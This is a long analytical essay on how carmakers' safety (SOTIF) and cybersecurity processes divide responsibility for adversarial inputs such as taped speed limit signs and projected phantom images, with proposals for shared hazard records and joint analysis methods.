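| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI safety, probably as a lack of robustness | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Safety, with "cybersecurity considerations" | Voluntary |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Cybersecurity, with adversarial examples named | None yet |

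Lawmakers and regulators are moving towards treating deliberately misleading inputs as a cybersecurity problem, while car standards are moving, more slowly and less openly, towards treating them as an AI safety problem. I don't think this amounts to joint ownership, which would require two teams to agree who does what. Here, different authors have put the same hazard on different lists. Pavlitska and colleagues list it twice deliberately, to study the links. Their hazard table includes misclassification due to "crafted adversarial inputs", and their threat table includes a sticker that makes a model see an empty road where there is a vehicle. Two separate departments could easily produce the same pair of entries without knowing it.

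### What a name on a list is worth

Listing a specific attack has some value, particularly if the list is binding. If the UN added altered road signs to Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155, every manufacturer seeking approval would have to assess them, and an authority could ask to see the result. Whether a sign belongs to the vehicle's electronics would then matter much less in practice.

Settling the question would still not tell the manufacturer how to do the assessment. NHTSA's guidance has included road sign modification since 2022, but it doesn't specify which alterations to test or how many failures are acceptable. The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a risk value for tape on a sign, but no method for measuring a neural network's resistance to it.

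Information security specialists outside the car industry are working on how to rate adversarial attacks. BSI has published a proposal for doing so in security evaluations under ISO/IEC 15408, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its example is a patch that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit. According to a 2026 ICCC conference abstract, eight national standards bodies supported the resulting project, ISO/IEC 25959, and its editors are now writing realistic attack scenarios. The project applies "attack potential" to deep learning. Attack potential is the same kind of measure as the points system for attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434.

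A finished standard of this sort would let an evaluator compare how hard two cameras are to fool, which neither car standard provides for today. It would probably suit tuned patches better than tape, because tape takes no expertise and any camera it fools would get the lowest score. The rating would not cover what the cruise control does when the camera is fooled, which people who know the vehicle would have to assess.

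## Does the hazard go unowned in practice?

A hazard can appear on several official lists while nobody at the carmaker works on it. People who say that misleading inputs fall into a gap could mean any of three things. There is a gap in scope if neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 covers the hazard, a gap in method if a standard covers it but gives engineers no suitable way to assess it, and a gap in assignment if the standard and method exist but the company has given nobody the job.

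### A gap in scope

How a company reads each standard determines whether the taped speed limit sign falls outside both. The table shows who is responsible for the sign under each pair of readings.

| | The cybersecurity team reads ISO/SAE 21434 strictly | The cybersecurity team reads ISO/SAE 21434 broadly |
|---|---|---|
| **The SOTIF team excludes every hostile act** | Nobody | Cybersecurity |
| **The SOTIF team excludes only attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities** | SOTIF | Cybersecurity, and perhaps SOTIF as well |

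Only one of the four combinations leaves neither team responsible for the sign, but it also gives both teams the least work. Each team could defend its own reading, and the hazard goes unowned only because nobody compares the two answers.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers counterfeit lidar pulses and forged messages even on a strict reading, so those attacks do not go unowned. Gao's *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Delft master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, argues more broadly that regulation concentrates on the vehicle and its components and neglects threats from the surroundings. That is fair for road signs but too strong in general, since UN Regulation No. 155 lists some attacks on sensors.

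Published safety cases can spread the broad exclusion. SMIRK, the pedestrian detector whose safety case left out attacks as a security matter, is a research system, so it probably had no cybersecurity team to handle them. Patel and colleagues still describe the work as a source of recommendations that industry can apply directly. They mention the limits of its simulated training data but not the exclusion of attacks. A company that copied the structure of the safety case could easily leave attacks out too.

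SMIRK is only one example, and other guidance for safety cases takes the opposite approach. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for arguing that an autonomous product is safe, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge. A developer who follows the standard would find it hard to leave them out of a safety case without comment.

### A gap in method

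SOTIF researchers have paid little attention to attackers. Patel and colleagues started with 1,014 search results and reviewed 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. In their review, the word "security" appears only in the acknowledgements and in the titles of references. They mention adversarial inputs twice, both times in a passage about future research, as something that makes neural networks unreliable. The two research gaps they identify are human factors and the lack of common criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures.

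This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the review's search terms did not include security or attacks. Its reference list omits at least one paper that combines the two subjects, the Mitsubishi Electric team's study of radar jamming. The review shows what SOTIF researchers usually write about, but it doesn't show that nobody has worked on the combination.

Published methods exist for combining safety and security analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a workflow in which safety and security analysts start from the same description of the system. The safety analysts rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well someone could control it, while the security analysts do a TARA. The two groups can then compare their goals.

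They rate the sticker that makes a model see an empty road as high impact, medium feasibility because the attacker has to get close, and high risk overall. They recommend training the model on misleading inputs (adversarial training) and making it more robust in the physical world. In their safety analysis, they give crafted inputs the worst rating for controllability because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on.

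Pavlitska and colleagues' workflow treats the neural network's behaviour as an asset whose integrity an attacker can damage. A taped sign falls under ISO/SAE 21434 only on this broad interpretation, which they adopt without argument. One of their security goals goes beyond accuracy and requires consistent performance in different driving scenarios. Taken literally, this would give the cybersecurity team most of the SOTIF team's work on perception. Their hazard analysis comes from ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448, so the workflow leaves out the SOTIF search for triggering conditions. They applied the workflow to a generic perception system, not to a company's product.

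Safety and cybersecurity may be easier to combine in testing than in analysis. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The group came from the car parts supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. One requirement is that a system's worst-case error stay within an allowed limit, whether the cause is bad weather, poor light or an adversarial attack. A tester therefore doesn't have to know whether somebody intended the error.

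Alagarswamy and colleagues highly recommend the requirement at all four of ISO 26262's risk levels and rate it as very testable, but they say that adapting it to a particular use takes major work. Someone has to decide how large an error to allow and which attacks to include in the worst case. Engineers can therefore rate and test misleading inputs, but they have no agreed threshold for a good enough result.

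### Following the sticker through a carmaker

Suppose a carmaker buys a camera from a supplier and builds a cruise control that adopts the speed limits the camera reads. The table shows how the company's two work streams would handle an altered sign. The last column shows what they have to pass to each other so that the hazard isn't overlooked.

| Stage | SOTIF work stream | Cybersecurity work stream | Handover that each side may assume |
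|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the hazard | Lists dirty and damaged signs, but may drop deliberate changes | Lists assets, but may leave out the speed limit reading | Each team tells the other what it has dropped |
| Rating it | Rates unintended acceleration by severity and controllability | Rates impact and feasibility, if the reading is on its list of assets | The safety rating reaches the security analyst |
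| Specifying the fix | Limits how far one sign can raise the speed | Sets a goal for protecting the reading | The goal reaches the people who train the camera's model |
| Testing the fix | Drives past altered signs on a test track | Tries to break into the software and its interfaces | Someone gives the track testers patterns that an attacker would use |
| Watching after release | Looks for unexpected behaviour in customers' cars | Looks for newly published attacks and reported vulnerabilities | A report reaches the team that can change the camera |

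ISO 26262's duty to communicate does not guarantee any of these handovers, since a regular meeting would satisfy it even if nobody mentioned road signs. Table 1 of ISO 21448 can't require them either, because it is in the introduction. A SOTIF engineer who removes the sign from the list can reasonably believe, without asking, that a colleague has taken it on.

The handover after release is easy to miss because similar reports arrive through different channels. The billboard that made Andy Weedman's Tesla brake is the sort of problem that reaches a carmaker as a customer complaint. The Ben Gurion University researchers, who caused the same error on purpose, contacted the companies through their security programmes. Different departments may investigate the two reports, and each may see only a rare oddity.

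Some attacks would not look like attacks to the company. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by the Ben Gurion team of Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, points out that a projected image leaves no evidence at the scene. In the team's billboard test, the stop sign was visible for only 125 milliseconds. A driver whose car braked for it would probably report unexplained braking, and the cybersecurity team would have no reason to look at the complaint.

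### The supplier boundary

Buying the camera from another company adds further handovers. Under ISO/SAE 21434, customer and supplier divide the security work in a cybersecurity interface agreement. They usually divide the safety work in a separate development interface agreement, which originated in ISO 26262. Different specialists may negotiate the two. The safety agreement could require the camera to read a certain share of ordinary signs correctly, while the security agreement could cover software updates and incident reporting. Altered signs might then appear in neither agreement.

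The supplier also can't judge the danger alone, because it knows why the camera misreads a sign but needs the carmaker to know what the error does to the car. McAfee put the number of vehicles with Mobileye's camera system at more than 40 million. In a car that only displays the speed limit, a misread sign is a nuisance, but in the Tesla it set the cruising speed.

When McAfee reported the tape to Tesla and Mobileye in 2019, the two companies had little reason to work on the problem together. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, as Digital Trends noted, although many older Teslas with the vulnerable version were still on the road. Neither company gave the split as its reason for leaving the older cameras unchanged. But an interface agreement written while two companies are developing a car may not help much once they stop working together.

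### What Tesla and Mobileye replied

The most direct evidence about how the hazard is assigned comes from what companies told researchers. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes three attacks on a Tesla Model S and Tesla's responses. In the first, a specially designed image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the automatic wipers. In the second, stickers on the road led Autopilot into the oncoming lane. In the third, the researchers broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a gamepad.

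Tesla used the word "vulnerability" only for the gamepad attack, and said it had fixed the main flaw before receiving the report. It said the wiper trick was neither a real situation nor "a safety or security issue". It called the lane stickers "not a real-world concern" because a driver can always take over. The Register (2019) could not establish whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws.

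Tesla used controllability, a SOTIF argument, to dismiss a security report about lane stickers. The argument is weak because it assumes an attentive driver, and many of the drivers in NHTSA's later crash review were inattentive. But Tesla's answer doesn't necessarily show that the hazard had no owner, since someone there had considered the danger and decided that it was acceptable.

Mobileye's reply to the Ben Gurion team is stronger evidence that the hazard goes unowned. The researchers had projected a false road sign in front of a Mobileye 630 PRO. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, they said Mobileye had told them there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because the system had seen an image of a street sign and should accept it. By denying a vulnerability, Mobileye rejected the cybersecurity claim, and by denying a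 flaw it seems to have rejected the SOTIF claim too.

However, the quotation reached the public through the researchers and then a journalist. In these experiments the Mobileye device gave the driver false notifications and did not control the car, so an error mattered less than it would in a Tesla. Tesla declined to comment to the researchers because they had switched on an experimental stop sign function for part of the work. The researchers replied that this had not influenced the tests in which the car braked for a projected person or followed projected lane markings. Threatpost asked both companies for comment but had received no reply by publication.

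Mobileye also rejected the security label for the tape. CDRInfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* quotes a spokesperson who said the altered sign "can confuse a human eye", so the company did not consider it an adversarial attack. Digital Trends attributed the same objection to Intel, Mobileye's owner. McAfee's account makes the objection doubtful, since many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Even a sign that confuses people can reveal a functional insufficiency, because a human driver who misread a 35 as an 85 would probably not speed up to 85 on an ordinary street.

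Despite this objection, Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera system handled the altered signs. If so, its engineers had improved how the system reads signs without anyone calling the tape an attack, which is how the SOTIF process should work.

These replies are anecdotes from two companies about three research projects. All date from 2019 or 2020, before ISO published either standard in full. They show that a company could reject both labels at that time, but they are weak evidence of how carmakers divide the work now.

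### Where a researcher can report a misread sign

The researchers who fooled the Tesla and the Mobileye device with projected images reported the problem through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. Yet they write that phantoms are ["definitely not bugs"], because the models never learned to distinguish real objects from fake ones and a programmer can't correct this with a simple patch. The problem they reported through a security channel is therefore close to a functional insufficiency.

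There is little evidence that companies formally exclude sensor deception from these programmes. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla telling the Tencent team that its report "isn't eligible for an award". The quotation doesn't include a reason. Tesla might have considered the lane stickers out of scope, or it might have refused because it had already fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack, which was also in the report. Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*, a reposted press report, claims that changes to the physical environment are "generally considered outside the scope" of attacks on self-driving systems, but cites no programme's terms.

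On its *Report a Vulnerability* page, Mobileye invites reports of any "security issue or vulnerability" without specifying whether stickers and projections count. It asks for the affected products, a description and any known exploits, and says that its product security team will review the email. Someone reporting a misread sign would have to work out where among these to put the sign's shape, the lighting and the viewing distance. The security team would then have to pass the report to the perception engineers, the same handover that can fail inside a carmaker.

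### Why the hazard may be in better hands than it seems

A competent carmaker can avoid the problem without a new standard by putting its SOTIF and cybersecurity engineers in one review and asking who will deal with altered signs. Safety and security specialists already write papers together, and the audit requirements from ZF and its partners show that a supplier, a security agency and a testing company can agree on a shared test. Carmakers rarely publish their internal reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many do this. The public replies of two companies are a poor sample, partly because replies that attract attention are likely to be dismissive.

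Real attacks of this kind also seem to be rare. In 2020 the phantom researchers said that nobody had encountered such an attack outside research. Tesla told Tencent that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the work in the report. McAfee described its results as "highly academic", but maintained that an adversary could use them to cause harm. A manufacturer with limited time might sensibly work on ordinary misreadings first. The absence of reports is better evidence that sticker attacks are rare than that projection attacks are, because stickers stay on the sign while projected images disappear.

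Laboratory results can also exaggerate the danger. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* accounted for production cars' stored memory of signs they have already detected. Attack success rates of 50% to 90% under earlier measures could then drop to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. By the researchers' estimate, the four cars in the road tests represented at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But the road tests covered only attacks that hide a sign. The stored memory makes those attacks harder but makes attacks with false signs easier.

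Drivers and additional sensors catch some of the remaining errors. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a business school professor, who agreed with Tesla that the lane problem was "not a bug". That is a reasonable view of the risk when an attentive driver supervises a level 2 car, though not of the camera's performance. It doesn't apply to a level 4 taxi, which doesn't rely on a driver to correct errors.

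Extra sensors help only if the car is designed to wait for them to agree. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian that had no depth, and Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy of reacting to what the camera sees even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. If they are right, Tesla had already weighed false braking against the danger of hitting a real person. Tesla has not made public whether it also considered someone projecting a pedestrian on purpose.

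## How can the two processes be joined so that someone owns the hazard?

A carmaker can adopt its own rule for who is responsible for altered signs without waiting for ISO. Engineers could defend at least five such rules, but each fails in some realistic case.

### Five rules and the cases that defeat them

Sorting by intent gives accidents to the SOTIF team and deliberate acts to the cybersecurity team. The best argument for it is that people, unlike snow, adapt, and security engineers are used to opponents who do. The rule fails when a customer reports that her car sped up beside a taped sign and nobody knows who put the tape there. Somebody will probably never find out, and until then neither team has to act.

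Engineers can sort inputs by point of entry without guessing at motives, but this doesn't separate attacks from natural hazards. The cybersecurity team would handle whatever arrives through a network or port, and the SOTIF team would handle whatever a sensor picks up. A camera can pick up fog, a taped sign, or infrared laser light that someone has bounced off a sign. The SOTIF team would therefore have to deal with the laser, which has almost no natural counterpart. Assigning the camera to the cybersecurity team instead would make that team responsible for fog.

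Asking whether nature could produce the input is a good way to choose who should lead the analysis, because someone can estimate how often a natural trigger occurs, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility for the fix. Suppose the SOTIF team takes the tape, the cybersecurity team takes the tuned sticker, and each has the sign classifier retrained. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* explains that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete, so each team's retraining would invalidate the other's test results.

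A company could instead give the hazard to whoever can build the countermeasure, which avoids arguing about definitions. But for the tape, the navigation team could compare the reading with a map, the cruise control team could limit how far one sign can raise the speed, and the camera supplier could retrain its model, so each could reasonably wait for the others. The company also can't use this rule to assign the hazard analysis, because nobody knows which countermeasures are possible until that analysis is done.

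Joint ownership by default ensures that no cause falls outside both teams, but it works badly for urgent decisions. When a researcher publishes a new way to mislead a sensor, for example, somebody has to decide quickly whether to switch off the feature in cars already on the road. The two owners have to agree first, and each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

These rules all assign causes. A company can instead assign a vehicle-level hazard, such as "the cruise control speeds up because it has a false speed limit", to one named person who keeps a list of every cause. The kind of attack then determines only which team leads the analysis of that cause, so a doubtful classification wastes some effort, but the hazard still has an owner. For example, the owner would refer a forged network message to the security team and check that it responds. This works only if the owner can influence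 the priorities of both the safety and security teams, which may be hard to arrange in a large company.

### One list of hazards for both analyses

The owner needs a way to combine the two teams' findings, and the simplest is to start both analyses from the same hazards. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 already list dangerous vehicle behaviours in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), SOTIF analysts reuse the listed hazards but not the integrity levels the HARA assigns to them.

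The security team can use the same list. According to *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), engineers at Bosch proposed deriving parts of the TARA from the HARA. The SAHARA method adds security threats to the HARA if they could affect safety. Part of the link already exists, because ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262 (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, 2020).

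For the taped sign, the team would write down "unintended acceleration" once. The SOTIF analysts would ask what conditions on the road could cause it. The security analysts would treat it as a damage scenario and ask what information would have to be wrong for it to happen. Starting from the acceleration would lead them easily to the speed limit value, the asset that was hard to find when the analysis began with the car's electronics.

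The wording of a shared hazard affects which causes it covers. ISO/SAE 21434 includes a worked example of a headlamp that dips automatically when a camera detects an oncoming vehicle. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) analyses this example and lists "unintended low beam" when no oncoming vehicle "is detected" among its hazards. Someone at the roadside with a bright lamp might make the camera detect a vehicle that isn't there. The headlamp would dip, but the hazard as worded would not apply, because the camera did detect something. Writing "when there is no oncoming vehicle" instead would cover faults, reflections and the person with the lamp.

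SOTIF analysts also need to change how they search for triggers. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* first adds one triggering condition at a time, so that analysts can tell which one caused the problem. That is sensible for natural conditions, but an attacker can combine conditions deliberately, for example by choosing a worn sign just after a bend and taping it at dusk. A second round of tests with combined conditions would be worth the effort for any trigger that people can arrange.

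The two ratings don't have to be merged. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning by Kaneko and colleagues that the HARA and the TARA differ too much in detail and focus to be simply merged. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, finds that the disciplines most need to cooperate when identifying risks and when deciding how to treat them. Each team can therefore rate risks in its own way between those two steps.

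### Working backwards from a command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the Mitsubishi Electric team used for its radar study, starts with the commands in a system. Its extension to security, STPA-Sec, keeps the same steps and adds threats when analysts look for causes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, developed this further and applied it to automatic emergency braking on an experimental vehicle:

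1. They defined the system and the losses to prevent.
2. They drew a diagram of which parts send commands and what information comes back, and matched it to the physical components and their connections to the outside world.
3. They listed the ways each command could be dangerous. One was braking when the obstacle was still farther away than the safe distance.
4. They worked backwards from each dangerous command to the events that could lead to it, and then rated the risk.

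Three of the routes to unnecessary braking were attacks. An attacker could send the lidar fake echoes, blind it with strong light, or break into the car's communication unit and forge a brake message. Li and colleagues found that the scenarios that led to security problems usually also led to unsafe commands, so the safety and security teams could share one search.

Every cause in their tree that isn't an attack is a component failure, so a reflective wall that fools a working lidar has no obvious place there. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025) fills this gap by adapting STPA to find triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies. In its example, a car drives over a kerb because snow covers the kerbstone and the car perceives lanes poorly.

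Combining the two approaches works well for the taped sign. The dangerous command is to accelerate to 85 mph where the limit is 35. The cruise control sends it because it has the wrong limit, which could come from a misread sign, an outdated map or a forged message. The team can list dirt, tape and tuned stickers together as causes of a misread sign. The diagram then shows that retraining the camera addresses only misread signs, while limiting sudden speed increases helps in all three cases.

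### Designs with known side effects

Dantas and Nigam start with solutions in the form of architecture patterns, which are standard designs that engineers often reuse, such as a firewall that filters messages or a monitor that checks another component. For each pattern, they record its purpose, the problem it solves, the assumptions it needs and its consequences for other concerns. They express this in a form that a program can check, so that the program can recommend patterns and warn about side effects. For example, a firewall might block a message that a safety function needs.

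The column for assumptions would be useful for misleading inputs. Checking a sign against a map helps only if the two sources don't share errors. If the map supplier updates its speed limits from readings by the same type of camera, a sign that stays taped for weeks could also corrupt the map. A team that had to write down its assumption that the two sources are independent would have a reason to ask the supplier where its data comes from.

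However, the program can't discover a misleading input by itself, because it works only from the threats and routes that analysts give it. In the headlamp example, the ways in from outside are Bluetooth, the mobile connection and the diagnostic port, and the roadside lamp uses none of them.

### Methods that include SOTIF

Most joint methods combine cybersecurity with functional safety and leave out SOTIF, where the taped sign fits best. Li and colleagues and Pavlitska and colleagues both follow ISO 26262. Matsumoto and Takahashi (2025) map the cybersecurity and functional safety processes onto a general systems engineering standard to remove duplicated work, but do not include ISO 21448.

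Pavlitska and colleagues found that implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, matter relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker could provoke them. A safety team working alone might therefore give them low priority. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings rest on their own judgement.

Sun and colleagues claim to be the first to analyse functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity together in one framework. They applied it to a hypothetical adaptive cruise control, listing faults, insufficiencies and threats and linking each to unintended acceleration, deceleration or holding of speed. Their most useful idea is to map every threat to the fault or insufficiency it would cause. A taped sign could then be listed as a threat linked to the misclassification of signs, so the safety and cybersecurity teams would share the same entry.

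They did not try this with a misleading input. The only data they analysed for threats was the car's own speed, and the threat with the largest effect was tampering with that data on its way to the engine controller. Limited image resolution ranked highest among the insufficiencies. They concluded that analysing one discipline alone is inadequate, but they did not also analyse the system one discipline at a time, so their study doesn't show what separate teams would have missed.

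Their arithmetic also shows the danger of merging the ratings. They multiply the score for faults and insufficiencies by the score for attacks. A difficult attack can score below 1, so including it can make the calculated risk lower than if there were no attack. The trigger's frequency also cancels out of their formula for how much each insufficiency contributes. Image resolution ranks first because they linked it to all three unsafe manoeuvres and each other insufficiency to only one. Keeping separate ratings in a shared record avoids both problems.

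### The taped sign in one record

The table shows what such a record could look like for a cruise control that adopts the speed limit its camera reads. The numerical limits are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car speeds up well beyond the limit because it has a false speed limit |
| Trigger | The camera reads a 35 mph sign as 85 |
| Natural causes | Dirt, wear, a careless repair |
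| Frequency of natural causes | An estimate from customers' cars |
| Deliberate causes | Tape, a tuned sticker, light that someone aims at the sign |
| Feasibility of deliberate causes | High for tape; lower for a tuned sticker or infrared light, with a review after each relevant publication |
| Countermeasures | A cross-check against the map; a limit of 15 mph on any increase that the driver hasn't confirmed; retraining with altered signs |
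| Owner | A named SOTIF engineer for the cruise control, with a named security analyst and a contact at the camera supplier |
| Test | Drives past taped and dirty signs; two weeks in which security testers try to make the car speed up with all the checks switched on |
| Field trigger | A newly published trick, a complaint of unexpected acceleration, or several cars whose camera and map disagree by more than 20 mph at the same sign |

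The team can use the feasibility entry to decide how much protection each deliberate cause requires. It could treat a highly feasible trigger as always present, so that the car has to behave safely even with the tape on the sign. For triggers of medium or low feasibility, the team could require at least one check that doesn't depend on the camera, and for those of very low feasibility it could only watch for new publications. The team would have to use its judgement to set the thresholds, write them down and justify them.

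The map cross-check handles tape and tuned stickers the same way. If the map shows 35 mph and the camera reads 85, the car keeps to 35. The check fails where the map has no limit for the road or an outdated one. If the car always chooses the lower value, someone could also slow cars on a motorway with a false 35 mph sign.

A limit on speed increases works without a map. It would stop a jump from 35 to 85 mph, but an increase to 50 could still be dangerous, and several altered signs in a row could raise the speed in stages. Driver confirmation would not be enough on its own, because the Teslas that McAfee tested already required a double-tap. The car would also have to show the new speed clearly before it accelerated. Drivers would have to confirm the increase every time they joined a motorway, even when the signs were genuine.

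Of the three, only retraining corrects the misreading itself, so it would also help on a car that displays the limit without acting on it. But it takes longer, depends on the supplier, and offers little assurance against the next tuned pattern.

The record can also support a company's formal arguments. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* notes that ISO/SAE 21434 recommends a cybersecurity case, which is an argument that the item is secure. The safety case and the cybersecurity case could refer to the same entry in the record. With such an entry, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* would have had to name someone to deal with attacks.

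### When a safety measure helps an attacker

Sometimes a measure that protects against accidents makes an attack easier. Many safety functions respond to a problem by moving to a safe state, often a stop. Anyone who can create the appearance of a problem can then stop the car, as protesters in San Francisco did with traffic cones. Dantas and Nigam's program includes rules for detecting when intruders could target a safety pattern. Their patterns concern electronics inside the car, but the same question applies to sensor checks. If a car brakes whenever its camera and lidar disagree, an attacker can make it brake by fooling just one of them.

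The team should therefore list the fallback as a separate hazard and ask how easily someone could provoke it. A gentler reaction may be possible. The cruise control could keep its current speed and alert the driver when the sign and the map disagree, so an attacker would gain very little from a false reading. A driverless taxi has fewer options. Engineers can make it *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working safely after a certain number of faults, but this requires extra equipment, which an attacker may also be able to interfere with.

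Security measures can also harm safety. Li and colleagues noted that encryption and authentication require additional computing and communication, which could delay emergency braking. This conflict matters more for forged messages than for the tape, since a painted sign has no sender for the car to authenticate.

### Publishing a weakness or keeping it quiet

SOTIF engineers benefit when people share triggering conditions. A company that learns of a misread sign can test its own cars for the same error, and a driver who knows about it can watch for it. Honda and Kia already list conditions that mislead their cameras. Security engineers have reason to be more careful about sharing, because publishing a trick reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs to use it.

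The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the manufacturer first and publish once it has had time to prepare a fix. McAfee did this with the tape. But this works less well when no fix is coming, as seemed true of the older cameras already on the road.

A company could separate what drivers need to know from what an attacker would need. The owner's manual can state that the car may read a damaged speed limit sign as showing a much higher limit, without showing where to put the tape. Other carmakers that use the same camera need the full details, which the supplier could give them in confidence. Secrecy has little value for a trick as simple as two inches of tape, which someone could discover by accident, but it is more useful for a tuned pattern that took months to develop. The hazard's owner can therefore use the feasibility entry in the record to help decide how much to publish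 and when.

### Quick updates and slow validation

Security teams expect to update software repeatedly throughout a car's life, while safety teams need time to show that each change is safe. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess argue that repeating the whole certification after every update is impractical. They cite the coordinator of an American defence research project, who said that changing a single line of code in aviation software can cost millions of dollars. They propose breaking the argument for a car's security into precise logical steps, so that engineers can revise only the steps an update affects. Engineers can also use this approach to check whether a new countermeasure would break a safety assumption, for example by delaying messages.

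This is much harder with a neural network. An engineer can often trace the effect of a changed line of code, but retraining a sign classifier can change how it classifies any sign. The classifier might learn to read taped signs but start misreading faded ones, so the SOTIF team has to repeat its tests on ordinary signs.

After a new trick becomes public, it therefore makes sense to start with changes outside the model. The team could lower the limit on speed increases, or temporarily stop the cruise control from adopting speed limits from the camera. These changes still need testing, but their effects are much easier to predict than those of retraining. The retrained model can follow once its tests are complete. If the team agrees on this order in advance, the owner can act on that Friday afternoon without having to choose between an unsafe car and an untested update.

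### The costs, and the evidence that it helps

Keeping the record takes little work, most of it spent understanding each other's terms. The countermeasures and the information that the methods need are larger burdens. Sun and colleagues note that their framework relies on detailed system designs and accident data, which companies often regard as sensitive. A supplier may not want to give a carmaker that much detail about its camera, and the security team may want to restrict who can read a list of ways to fool the car.

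Joint work can also save effort. *Differences and Synergies Between Functional Safety, SOTIF, and Cybersecurity*, a web page from a company that sells software quality tools, describes a German research project that paired safety activities with similar security activities. For example, a company could use one set of coding rules for both purposes when checking small units of software. According to the page, aligning the two processes in practice remains a research problem. Coding rules would not help with the taped sign, so the savings might free up effort for joint work on misleading inputs, but they don't show that such work is effective.

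There is almost no direct evidence that joint processes reduce risk. The people who invented the methods also wrote the case studies, which usually cover a single function. Li and colleagues compared their method with others and claim that it identifies a wider range of causes, but they did not test whether it prevents accidents. Sun and colleagues call their framework conceptual and plan to compare the share of hazards it finds with the share found by established methods. Nobody seems to have compared a joint team with two separate teams that talk regularly, which is the alternative most carmakers could adopt right away.
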